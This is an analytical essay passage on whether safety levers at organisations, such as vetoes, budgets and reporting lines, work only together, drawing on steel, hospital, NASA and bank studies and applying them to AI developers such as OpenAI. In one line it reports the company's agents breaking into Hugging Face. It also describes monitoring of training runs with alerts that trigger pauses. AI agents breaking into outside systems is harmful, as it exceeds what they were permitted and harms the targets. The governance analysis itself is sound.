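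Lines with the full system did best, as the bundle view predicts, but lines with the limited system had almost two fifths of the full gain. In the invented four-step chain, a company with one lever had a fortieth of the full gain, and one with three levers had only a third. Steel lines apparently do not work like that chain, or their steps were not as weak to begin with.

An earlier version of the paper, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995), reported that adopting one innovation alone had no effect on productivity. This is consistent with the gains from the limited system if teams and communication work only in combination but don't require the other practices. The bundle that matters may then be much smaller than the full list. That would help reformers, since a company is more likely to accept two changes than seven.

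Ichniowski and Shaw take one explanation of why practices work better together from Milgrom and Roberts. Operators know things about the production line that managers don't, and problem-solving teams can get them to share that knowledge. But someone who suggests a labour-saving idea may lose their job because of it, so the teams work better where the company has promised job security. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer who finds a fault in a model about to launch may risk their job by reporting it.

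The steel data cannot show which practices caused the gains. In January 1992, no line had any of the main innovations without some regular communication between managers and workers, so nobody could observe the effect of incentive pay without communication. Testing whether two practices are complements requires results from lines with both, with neither, and with each one alone. For many pairs, only two or three of these four combinations existed in the steel industry.

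Some lines changed their practices during the study, so the researchers could also compare a line with its own past. The gains were nearly the same as in the comparison between lines, at 2.5 points for the limited system and 3.5 for the extensive one. This is the study's best evidence that the practices caused the improvement, because the workers and equipment stayed the same. But no line moved into the full system during the study. The 6.2-point estimate for that system comes entirely from comparing lines that already had it with lines that did not, and newer plants were considerably more likely to have the innovations.

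Even the before-and-after comparison leaves some doubt about what caused the gains. Ichniowski and Shaw found that old production lines tended to change their work practices under threat of closure, often when new managers arrived. Operators who fear losing the plant may keep a line running better under any system. The researchers looked for other changes that could explain the gains during their visits and found none, but they could easily have missed a change in how hard people were working.

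Later work on steel gives less support to the strict claim that practices work only together. Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw, in *Opportunity Counts*, found that group incentive pay raised productivity on average and that adding teams raised it further. Together the two added more than 3,000 tons of steel a year, worth over $1.4 million. Incentive pay was thus useful on its own, but these results don't establish whether the two are complements, because that depends on what teams achieve without incentive pay.

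### What 73 studies found

Ennen and Richter searched leading journals from 1988 to 2008 and found 73 studies that tested whether combinations of elements affected results in real organisations. The elements ranged from technology and staff skills to corporate strategy. Whether a study found an effect depended heavily on its method.

In 44 of the studies, researchers tested interactions between a few separate elements. Nineteen of these found complements in every test, 20 in only some, and five in none. In the other 29 studies, researchers compared whole systems, as in the steel study. Twenty-four of these fully supported complementarity, or 23 by another count in the same paper.

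The results of studies of pairs and studies of whole systems differ most for staff management. Three of the studies together tested 18 pairs of practices, such as training and profit sharing, and found that only three were complements. With 18 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance. Three other studies examined many of the same practices as whole systems, and all three found complementarity.

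Ennen and Richter think that tests of pairs leave out other elements that matter. Another explanation is that comparing whole systems is an easier test to pass, because a company with every practice will outperform a company with none even if the effects only add up. In the earlier example of a veto and information rights, additive levers would still have raised the number of stopped releases from 5 to 13, and a researcher who saw only those two figures might well attribute the increase to the combination.

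Ennen and Richter meant to count only effects beyond those of the separate elements. But they acknowledge that the studies of staff practices as systems largely leave open what each element contributes. Without knowing the elements' separate effects, it is hard to be sure that their combined effect is larger than the sum.

The studies of pairs have the opposite weakness, because they can easily miss an interaction that exists. Suppose a researcher divides N companies equally among the four combinations of two levers (neither, either one alone, or both), and results vary between companies with variance σ². To estimate the average effect of one lever, the researcher compares the half of the companies that have it with the half that don't, and the estimate has variance 4σ²/N. Estimating the interaction requires combining the averages of all four quarters, each with variance 4σ²/N, so the estimate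 has variance 16σ²/N. Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect therefore requires four times as many companies. Some of the studies that found no interaction were probably too small to detect one.

Carree, Lokshin and Belderbos (2010) warn in *A note on testing for complementarity and substitutability* that studies of several practices have drawn conclusions from potentially biased estimates of how pairs of practices interact.

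Complements in the review tended to be unlike each other. Skills in research and development often made a company's strategy or organisation more productive, but in one study they were substitutes for expertise in patent law. By analogy, an AI developer that already has a good audit team should probably look for someone with the power to act on that team's findings before it hires another audit team.

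The evidence for partial adoption is less encouraging for whole companies than for steel production lines. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a European survey of changes in companies' structures, processes and boundaries with other firms, found little benefit from piecemeal change. The few companies that made the full set of changes performed well, but managers able to change so much at once may be unusually good at other things too, which could explain some of that performance.

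### When good companies adopt everything

The same doubt applies to nearly all this research. Well-run companies adopt more practices, and they also get better results for reasons unrelated to those practices. A bundle may therefore be a sign of good management and do little to improve it.

Differences in how well companies are run could create a false interaction between safety levers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-run AI developer with no levers stops 50% of dangerous releases and a badly run one stops 10%. Each lever adds 10 percentage points at either kind of company, whatever else is in place, so the levers are additive by construction. But well-run companies are much more likely to have both levers.

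| Levers in place | Share of these companies that are well run | Releases they would stop without levers | Releases they do stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| One | 30% | 22% | 32% |
| Both | 90% | 46% | 66% |

A researcher who could see only the first and last columns would conclude that the first lever adds 18 points and the second adds 34, and would mistake these additive levers for strong complements. If instead 70% of the companies with one lever were well run, that group would stop 48% of dangerous releases. The first lever would then appear to add 34 points and the second 18, so the same levers would look like substitutes.

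Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complementarity in Organizational Design*, analyse this problem in general. They model a company that chooses several practices at once, where the costs and benefits of each practice vary in ways the company may know about but the researcher cannot observe. Several common tests for complementarity then give the wrong answer. The direction of the error depends on whether the practices really are complements and on whether companies that benefit unusually from one practice also tend to benefit unusually from another. Under some conditions several tests err in a similar direction, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

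Researchers have two main kinds of data, one on which practices companies adopt and the other on how well companies perform with each combination.

Adoption data can show that two practices are complements when something changes the cost of only one of them. For example, a subsidy might make outside audits cheaper and lead companies to adopt more audits and more vetoes. If the subsidy affected vetoes only through audits, managers must find a veto more useful when they have an audit. A correlation between audits and vetoes would not be enough to show this.

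Researchers who infer that practices are complements because firms adopt them together also assume that managers know what works and choose accordingly. Even if managers do, their choices show only which levers work together to serve the managers' own goals. If managers prefer a veto that rarely stops anything, they will avoid pairing it with information rights, and the two levers will look like substitutes in the adoption data even if they would work well together for the public.

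Performance data avoid this difficulty because they measure results directly, so managers' motives don't have to match the public's. But researchers need data from companies with every combination of practices, including combinations that work poorly. If managers chose perfectly, few companies would adopt half of a bundle that works only as a whole, and researchers would have little to compare the full bundle with. This is less of a problem for new practices, because companies still experimenting with them will sometimes choose badly.

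Athey and Stern propose estimating one set of equations for performance and another for adoption together. The method requires outside influences that change which practices companies adopt but are unrelated to the hidden benefits of those practices. Klein (2007) explains in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* that these influences have to be specific to each practice.

One such influence is not enough, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a regulator draws lots and gives overseers at half of a group of AI developers full information rights. These rights lead to 40 more stopped releases at companies that already have a veto and 5 more at companies without one. Both figures are correct averages for their groups. But the companies with a veto chose to have it, and they may also have chosen more determined overseers, who might have made good use of the information even without a veto,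 by persuading the board or threatening to resign.

The regulator can say that information rights do more good at companies with a veto, but not that the veto is the reason. To show that, the regulator would have to assign vetoes by lot too. Chance would then spread determined overseers across all four arrangements, and if a difference of 35 remained, it would be hard to explain except by the combination of the two levers. A test of whether two levers make each other work better therefore needs random variation, or something close to it, in at least two practices.

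Researchers seldom find even one good source of such variation. *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, a recent study of a nationally representative sample of Canadian firms, takes its variation from regional differences in how steeply income tax rises with earnings. Where the tax rises steeply, an employee keeps less of a large bonus, so performance pay should be less attractive to everyone. The results suggest that performance pay and delegating decisions to lower-level staff are complementary. The tax differences give good reason to think that performance pay itself matters, but weaker reason to think that delegation does, since firms that delegate may also differ in other ways that make bonuses effective.

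Ichniowski and Shaw (2009), in *Insider Econometrics*, point out that a randomised trial measures the average effect across all the companies in it, whereas a manager wants to know what will happen in one particular company. Companies that choose to adopt a practice may be those that gain most from it, in which case a trial that included reluctant companies would show a smaller effect than a study of voluntary adopters. A legislator who plans to bind every AI developer should want the average. With safety levers, the effect could instead be larger among reluctant companies, because those that most need a veto may be the least willing to create one.

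### Safety committees in Oregon

Uptime is very different from safety. Apart from studies of risk officers at banks, the closest evidence is about workplace accidents, hospital infections and corporate misconduct.

In 1991 Oregon began to require safety committees in workplaces. Under a later version of the requirement, in Oregon Revised Statutes (2015), committees had to have equal numbers of employees and employer representatives, and the employees had to be volunteers or chosen by their peers. Employers had to pay them for their time on the committee and keep written records that the state could inspect. On paper, the committees had independence, time and a record of their work.

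Weil (1999), in *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes for or supplements to labor unions?*, compared government safety inspection records from the two years before and the two years after committees became mandatory, in workplaces with and without a union. Enforcement of safety law strengthened considerably in union workplaces and only slightly in the others, widening the gap between them. If committees did the same job as unions, they should have helped most where there was no union.

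Weil's comparison is close to a direct test for complements, with the committee as one lever and the union as the other. It has an advantage over the steel study because the state imposed the committees, so employers did not choose when to adopt them. But unions were not randomly assigned, and unionised workplaces may differ from others in size or in the danger of the work. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the committees did more in union workplaces and weaker evidence that the union was the reason.

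A union could plausibly have made the difference by defending committee members who annoyed managers and by providing staff who knew how to call in an inspector. Oregon's law gave every workplace a committee but could not guarantee that support, and where it was missing, the committee had almost no measured effect. The outcome measured was enforcement, however, and a committee can make a workplace safer without changing enforcement if it persuades managers to fix hazards.

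### Catheter bundles in intensive care

Hospitals use central lines, which are catheters that run into a large vein, and bacteria that enter along them can cause fatal bloodstream infections. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American nonprofit, promoted a bundle of five measures to prevent these infections. Staff clean their hands, use full sterile barriers, disinfect the skin with chlorhexidine, choose a suitable place to insert the line, and check every day whether the patient still needs it.

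In *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units*, Furuya, Dick and colleagues (2011) surveyed infection control managers at 250 hospitals with 415 intensive care units. They asked whether each unit had a written policy, whether anyone monitored compliance, and how often staff complied. Of these units, 312 also supplied infection rates, which averaged 2.1 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

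Almost half of the units had a written policy on the whole bundle. A policy alone was not associated with fewer infections, and neither was a policy with monitoring if staff complied less than 95% of the time. Infections were lower only in units that had a policy, monitored it and reported compliance of at least 95%. Just 38% of the units that monitored the bundle reached that level.

The policy, the monitoring and the compliance are stages in carrying out one reform, so the results for them support the bundle view less than they first appear to. They do count against judging AI developers by their written policies. The clinical measures are the actual bundle, and the results for them were quite different.

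In this part of the analysis, Furuya and colleagues left out chlorhexidine and looked at sterile barriers, choice of site and daily checks. Units that reliably complied with at least one of the three had 1.03 fewer infections per 1,000 catheter days. They estimated that an average unit that complied with none would cut its rate by 38%, from 2.72 to 1.69, if it reliably complied with just one. They found no significant further benefit from complying with everything.

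| Reliable compliance with | Change in infections per 1,000 catheter days | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three measures | −1.03 | −1.86 to −0.20 |
| The whole bundle | −0.32 | −2.17 to 1.54 |

This is the clearest result against the view that practices work only in bundles. A unit seems to have gained a lot from following one measure properly. If each measure worked only alongside the others, a unit that used barriers reliably but chose its insertion sites carelessly would have gained little.

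The estimate for the whole bundle is too imprecise to show that the other measures add nothing. Few units complied with every measure, and the confidence interval includes a reduction twice as large as the estimated reduction for a single measure. The comparison also understates the bundle's effect, because it compares fully compliant units with all others, including those that had already cut infections by complying with one or two measures.

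A unit that reliably follows one practice may also be careful in general, so its better results may not be due to that practice. Furuya and colleagues checked for this using pneumonia among patients on ventilators. If careful units, or units that exaggerated their record, explained the result, compliance with the catheter bundle should also have gone with fewer cases of pneumonia, but it did not. That makes general carefulness a less likely explanation, though a unit can be especially careful with catheters.

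Hospitals that introduced whole bundles have reported larger improvements. *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection* (Padilla Fortunatti, 2017) describes an intensive care unit that introduced one bundle for inserting catheters and another for maintaining them. There were 1.52 infections per 1,000 catheter days with the bundles, against 3.48 in a comparison group. Staff complied with the insertion bundle 94.7% of the time but with the maintenance bundle only 62.9% of the time, so bundles can probably have some effect even when compliance is below 95%.

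Studies of bundled practices rarely show which measures mattered. *The applications, complications, and management of neonatal peripherally inserted central catheters (n-PICCs)*, a review of catheter care for newborns, describes a hospital where an extended bundle was associated with a fall from 10.0 to 2.2 infections per 1,000 catheter days. According to the review, other improvements at the hospital or changes in its patients could account for some of this, and the contribution of each measure remains unknown. Doctors have little reason to find out, since it would be hard to justify withholding a cheap and probably useful precaution from sick infants. AI developers may likewise find it hard to justify withholding a safety lever to measure its effect.

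### Ethics programmes and the order of adoption

A code of conduct, a hotline and an ethics officer are closer to the levers that reformers propose for AI developers. A 2015 analysis of a survey of 5,065 employees of American companies covered nine such components. Employees saw less unethical behaviour at companies with an ethics programme, and the more components a company had, the less they saw.

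A steady improvement with each additional component fits the additive view better than the bundle view. However, counting components would give a company the same credit for accountability policies, which had the strongest relationship with good behaviour, as for pre-hire screening, which had none.

The analysis also proposed an order for adopting the practices. A company would start with a code of ethics, then add training, accountability policies, monitoring and auditing, and procedures for investigating and correcting misconduct. These five were directly related to less unethical behaviour. An ethics officer, a reporting line and incentive policies would come later because they were only indirectly related to it.

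The survey result is a problem for reformers who would start with a safety officer or a hotline. A hotline may do little until the company has rules and someone to investigate reported violations. If so, the hotline complements the earlier components, and the survey can support adding components one at a time while also considering which ones are already in place.

The order deserves less confidence than the general finding. It is based on employees' answers, and no experiment varied the sequence. American companies also tend to adopt the components in roughly this order, so companies with the later components may simply have older programmes. Employees who think well of their employer may also notice more of its ethics policies and less of its misconduct, which would make every component look more effective.

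### From common failures to rare ones

These studies all measured frequent events. A steel line stops many times a month, and a large hospital has enough infections to calculate a rate. The failures that matter most at an AI developer are severe and, with luck, very rare, and only about a dozen companies could have one.

Suppose a study follows ten developers for ten years. Five have a complete bundle of safety levers and a 1% chance of a severe failure each year. The other five have no levers and a 4% chance. Even though the bundle prevents three quarters of severe failures, the researchers should expect only about two failures in the group without levers and one or none in the group with them. There is roughly a one in four chance that the companies with the bundle would have at least as many failures as the others. Measuring how two levers interact would require dividing the same ten companies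 among four combinations of those levers.

Researchers could study smaller failures instead of severe ones, such as missed test results or overruled warnings, which are common enough to count. But a lever may affect small and severe failures differently. In the hospitals, reliable compliance with the catheter bundle had no measurable effect on pneumonia in the same units. At an AI developer, a reporting line might reveal hundreds of minor faults and still fail when a report threatens the company's most important launch.

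The size of the interaction could also differ between steel mills and AI developers. Ichniowski and Shaw found that uptime rose because operators watched the line more closely and suggested improvements. Each suggestion is useful by itself, so a partial system can produce partial gains. But preventing a severe failure may depend on one warning reaching the right person and that person acting in time. The steel results are therefore a better guide to whether safety levers reduce routine errors than to whether they would prevent a severe failure.

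The managers in the steel and hospital studies also wanted the practices to succeed, so the studies probably overstate what a single lever would achieve under managers who would prefer it to fail.

Oregon's mandate is closer to that situation, since it bound employers whether or not they wanted a committee. Enforcement barely changed where no union backed the committee.

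## Whether a veto works without its own budget and reporting line

Members of Oregon's safety committees were paid by the employers whose workplaces they inspected, so a member who insisted on an expensive repair was annoying their own employer. Someone with a veto at an AI developer is in the same position unless people other than the managers under review fund the veto holder's work and decide their career prospects.

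### What it takes to use a veto

A veto holder needs evidence to justify stopping a release. Suppose testers suspect that a model can break into well-defended computer systems. To confirm this, they need engineers who can build realistic targets and enough computing power to run the model against those targets many times. If the product team controls the engineers and the computing power, it can prevent a stop without challenging the veto, simply by saying that every machine is busy until after the launch.

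If the executive whose launch was delayed also sets the veto holder's pay and next job, the veto holder suffers for stopping a release whether or not it was dangerous. Stopping a safe release is expensive, and everyone knows the veto holder is to blame. It often looks much the same when the release was dangerous, because the disaster never happens.

A simple model shows how evidence and career risk interact. Let p be the probability, in the veto holder's judgement, that a release is dangerous. Suppose the veto holder values stopping a dangerous release at 1, counts stopping a safe one as a loss of 1, and pays a career cost K for any stop. A stop is worthwhile to the veto holder if

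p − (1 − p) − K > 0

which means that p must exceed (1 + K)/2. With no career cost, the veto holder will stop anything that is more likely than not to be dangerous. With a career cost of 0.9, the veto holder must be 95% sure. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous release looks 30% likely to be dangerous without proper tests and 90% likely with them.

| | Career at risk (must be 95% sure) | Career protected (must be 50% sure) |
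|---|---|---|
| **No testing budget (30% sure)** | No stop | No stop |
| **Testing budget (90% sure)** | No stop | Stop |

The veto holder has the same formal power in all four cells and uses it in only one.

With different numbers, one reform could be enough, or neither might be needed. If tests made the veto holder 97% sure that a release was dangerous, a budget would be enough without career protection. If an untested release looked 60% likely to be dangerous, protection would be enough without a budget. If the veto holder was 97% sure of the danger without any tests, the veto would work with neither. A veto without a budget or protection is therefore likely to stop obvious dangers but let ambiguous ones through.

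The effect of a veto also depends on what happens if the veto holder does nothing. The table assumes that a release goes ahead unless the veto holder objects. If a release instead needs the veto holder's signature, they can refuse to sign until someone pays for tests, just as an overseer can withhold clearance to get information. A signature rule can therefore partly replace a protected budget. It does less for a veto holder who fears for their job, since refusing to sign angers the same executives.

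### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing 81.9 seconds into the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure were as responsible for the accident as the foam.

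The investigators concluded that NASA officials were wrong to say any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. The headquarters safety office also had formal power to stop a flight, since it signed a certificate before each launch, but a task force had already reported in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. The task force had proposed giving such a function one of "three keys" to every launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others.

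The way safety work was funded was part of the problem. The shuttle programme bought safety services from the safety offices at NASA's centres, so its own funding affected how much safety work it could buy, and the safety experts depended on it for their livelihoods. The programme manager's own safety staff was one person. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's decisions or argue against them in meetings where the other side almost always had more information and better means of analysis.

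The reporting lines were no better. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles spanning the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. This official had to judge their own work, because they advised the programme manager on safety and also ran the review meant to give headquarters an independent opinion.

After foam struck the shuttle Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of it in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the damage was dangerous without pictures that might have shown it. They relied on a computer model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Safety staff did not step in, and worried emails from other engineers never reached the managers running the mission. None of these engineers held a veto, but a veto holder would have lacked the same evidence.

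Besides money, the investigators cited overconfidence, pressure to keep the International Space Station on schedule, and a long habit of treating foam damage as routine maintenance. Safety staff with their own budget might have shared that habit. NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months, when a fault such as bad wiring could obviously lead to the loss of a mission. The model predicts roughly this behaviour for a safety organisation without secure funding.

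NASA had also tried a new reporting line without a separate budget. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety chief who would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority across the agency. NASA created the post but withheld the direct authority, and safety work elsewhere in the agency depended on other programmes for funds. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. It recommended central funding, which NASA had still not introduced when Columbia was lost.

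The shuttle made 87 successful flights between the two accidents. An administrator looking at that record would have had little reason to think the safety office lacked anything.

### What NASA did with the recommendation

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA give its safety bodies power, money and a reporting line together. An independent technical authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each launch was ready. Only this authority could grant waivers, which allow a flight to go ahead although a part does not meet the standard. The programme had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of these waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility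 for cost or schedule. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct command of the programme's safety staff.

One of its models was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks launches for the US Air Force and is free of cost and schedule pressure. The investigators cited a failure probability of 2.9% for rockets launched under this system and 14.6% for commercial ones. Independence probably accounts for only part of this fivefold difference, because the Air Force may also have used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch.

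The investigators also saw a danger in separation. They found that NASA's system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence to affect the shuttle's design. A safety team with its own budget still has to be close enough to the work to know what is going on.

NASA was slow to respond. In January 2004 the Return to Flight Task Group (2004), an outside panel NASA had set up to check its progress, reported that the detailed plan for the technical authority was still unfinished. NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials. Under NASA's rules, these officials' funding does not come from the programmes they check.

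In June 2006, before the second flight after the accident, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both declined to recommend launching because they were worried about foam on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither fought the decision, since the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the flight went well. Independent funding may have made it easier for them to object, but they still had no veto. NASA had replaced a nominal power to stop flights, which lacked support, with well-supported advice.

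The Return to Flight Task Group found it hard to judge NASA's reforms separately. It wrote in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that a large majority of the changes required before the next flight relied on the results of other changes. One of the few exceptions was a rule requiring two people to attend the final inspection of certain areas. Seven members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) added in the same report that assessing the changes one at a time might leave an impression of accomplishment that did not reflect the whole effort. These are the judgements of experts who had watched the reforms for two years but did not measure any interactions between them.

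### Risk officers in banks

The evidence from NASA covers one organisation and two accidents. Banks allow a broader comparison because many have a chief risk officer whose job is to restrain colleagues who are making money.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, American banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and a better return on equity than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or another executive. Standard measures of good governance, such as the independence of the board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results. So the reporting line seems to matter more than those standard measures.

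The study cannot show that the reporting line would have helped on its own. A board that wants to hear from its risk officer directly may also give that officer more staff and take their warnings more seriously. Separating these effects would have required comparing banks whose risk officers had similar budgets and powers but different reporting lines.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) combined several features into one index for about seventy of the largest American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had experienced members. Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and less tail risk (the danger of rare but very large losses) during it. High scores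 also went with less tail risk over the longer period from 1995 to 2010.

Tail risk is closer than share returns to what matters at an AI developer. But the index, like the scores for AI developers, is a weighted sum, so we cannot tell from it whether a well-paid risk officer and a good committee reinforce each other. It also doesn't include a veto or a budget. At most, we can conclude that banks that gave risk officers status and access did better in a crisis. Even then, the banks' general prudence may explain both the risk officers' standing and the better results.

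A similar study of AI developers would have little data, because the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero across the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

### Laws that grant several levers together

Some legislators and regulators have acted without such evidence. Three sets of rules each give an internal checker a different combination of several levers.

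The US regulation 21 CFR 211.22 requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit. The unit approves or rejects ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs, along with any procedure that affects a drug's quality. It may also examine production records for errors. The unit must have adequate laboratories, evidently because the power to reject a batch is of little use to a unit that cannot test it. But the regulation does not specify whom the unit must report to, or protect its head from dismissal.

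Under Article 38 of the European Union's data protection regulation, an organisation that needs a data protection officer must give that officer the necessary resources and access to the data. The officer reports to the highest level of management and takes no instructions on how to do the job, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. However, the officer can only advise and monitor, so the role has resources and a reporting line but no veto.

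The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, applies the approach to AI developers. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and independently checking the most serious risks, and give the people responsible suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The code treats independence and freedom from retaliation as signs of a healthy risk culture, but it does not require companies to give any of these people a veto.

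| | US drug quality unit | EU data protection officer | EU code for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Yes | No | Not required |
| Resources | Adequate laboratories | Whatever the tasks require | Appropriate staff, money and computing power |
| Reporting line | Not specified | Highest management | Oversight at board level |
| Protection from dismissal | Not specified | Yes, for doing the job | Encouraged |

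Experience with data protection officers suggests that writing levers into law does not guarantee them. In 2023, data protection authorities across Europe jointly examined these officers' working conditions and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and received no instructions on how to do their work. But the authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, had conflicting duties, or did not report regularly to top management. The true position may be worse, because the organisations and officers were reporting on themselves.

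Regulators can act on such failings. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran audit, risk and compliance, and so had to check those departments' decisions. The official with four roles at NASA had a similar conflict, but no outside body could order NASA to end it.

American inspectors regularly cite drug companies for failing to write down their quality unit's duties or to follow them. But the unit's power is quite different from a data protection officer's, because a drug normally needs the unit's approval before it goes on sale. A company that understaffs the unit therefore delays its own products.

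A signatory to the EU code could meet the requirements in the last three rows of the table and still let only its chief executive stop a release. Its safety staff would then be in roughly the same position as NASA's in 2006. Their advice would be better informed than before, but the chief executive could still overrule it.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Like a veto, a budget can exist in name only. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

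The promise covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, so if the company's total supply tripled, the team's share would fall below 7%. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%.

Sutskever lost his board seat in November 2023 after voting to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. He and the team's other leader, Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI disbanded the team that month. By August, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of extremely powerful AI had left, according to a former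 OpenAI governance researcher quoted in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

OpenAI said it ended the team to integrate its work more deeply into the rest of the company's research. Replying to Leike, Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI has not published how much computing power the team received.

OpenAI's Superalignment team did research and had no veto, so its history is evidence about budgets. The same managers allocated chips to products and to the team, and nobody outside could check the total or make them deliver the compute it was promised. Having a leader on the board did not solve this, although Sutskever held his seat for only about the team's first four months.

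A similar promise might have more force today if a company put it in its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A fifth of a leading developer's computing power is worth far more than $1 million, so the fine would matter mainly because it would make the broken promise public.

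### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team was responsible for working out whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. Its position became unclear in the summer of 2026.

In July, OpenAI changed the reporting line for all its safety teams. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relays a report by Wired that the teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, who would hold the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

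In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and a day later added a company spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

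In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate kinds of risk, but the accounts differ on whether a preparedness team still exists around them. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a similar gap at NASA, where no one in the shuttle programme was responsible for combining the risks of the separate systems into one assessment. OpenAI says Jain has that responsibility at the company. Outsiders do not know how many staff and how much computing power she controls, or whether she can overrule a research leader.

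OpenAI's structure is defensible because safety staff who work alongside researchers hear about problems early and can change how the company trains a model, which NASA's isolated safety engineers could not do for the shuttle. But one executive now answers for both research progress and safety. When the two conflict, she may settle the matter herself before it reaches the chief executive or the board. Kolter's safety committee, which sits outside this hierarchy, may never learn of the disagreement.

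Within days of the team's reported end, OpenAI paused all internal work with its coming model Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level, at which a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

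OpenAI went further on 18 August, when it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

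OpenAI's slowdown of the Astra release is the best evidence so far that a developer can stop valuable work without a separately funded team that holds a veto. A written rule may have triggered the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's preparedness framework, which dates from 2023, required it. When a rule sets in advance what must happen if a test result crosses a line, an individual has less to decide and so is exposed to less blame.

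But the pauses don't show whether a veto would work against management's wishes, because OpenAI has not revealed who made the decisions or whether anyone senior objected. The danger was also unusually plain, since the Hugging Face break-in was recent and public. NASA also grounded the shuttle when the danger was plain. A harder test would be an ambiguous result shortly before an important launch, with no recent scandal. The pause was also temporary, as most are. By September OpenAI had rated Astra as critical and was preparing to release it widely with added safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

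One of the new measures does change the position of the people who have to call a stop. OpenAI now monitors training runs that use tools, and the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers faced, who had to prove danger to get pictures. Someone who pauses a run is also following a procedure, which should carry less risk for them than a personal objection would.

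The monitoring also has a kind of budget. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That figure happens to match the Superalignment promise, but Superalignment had to ask for its chips. The monitoring requirement applies to every covered run, so the computing power for monitoring grows with the activity. Managers could still relax the requirement without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

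### Records that would settle the question

To test whether a veto works without its own budget and reporting line, a company would have to count serious findings, such as test results that cross a danger threshold, and the stopped releases that followed. For each finding, it would also have to record who paid for the test, whom the tester reported to, and what happened over the next two years to the job of the person who decided whether to stop the release.

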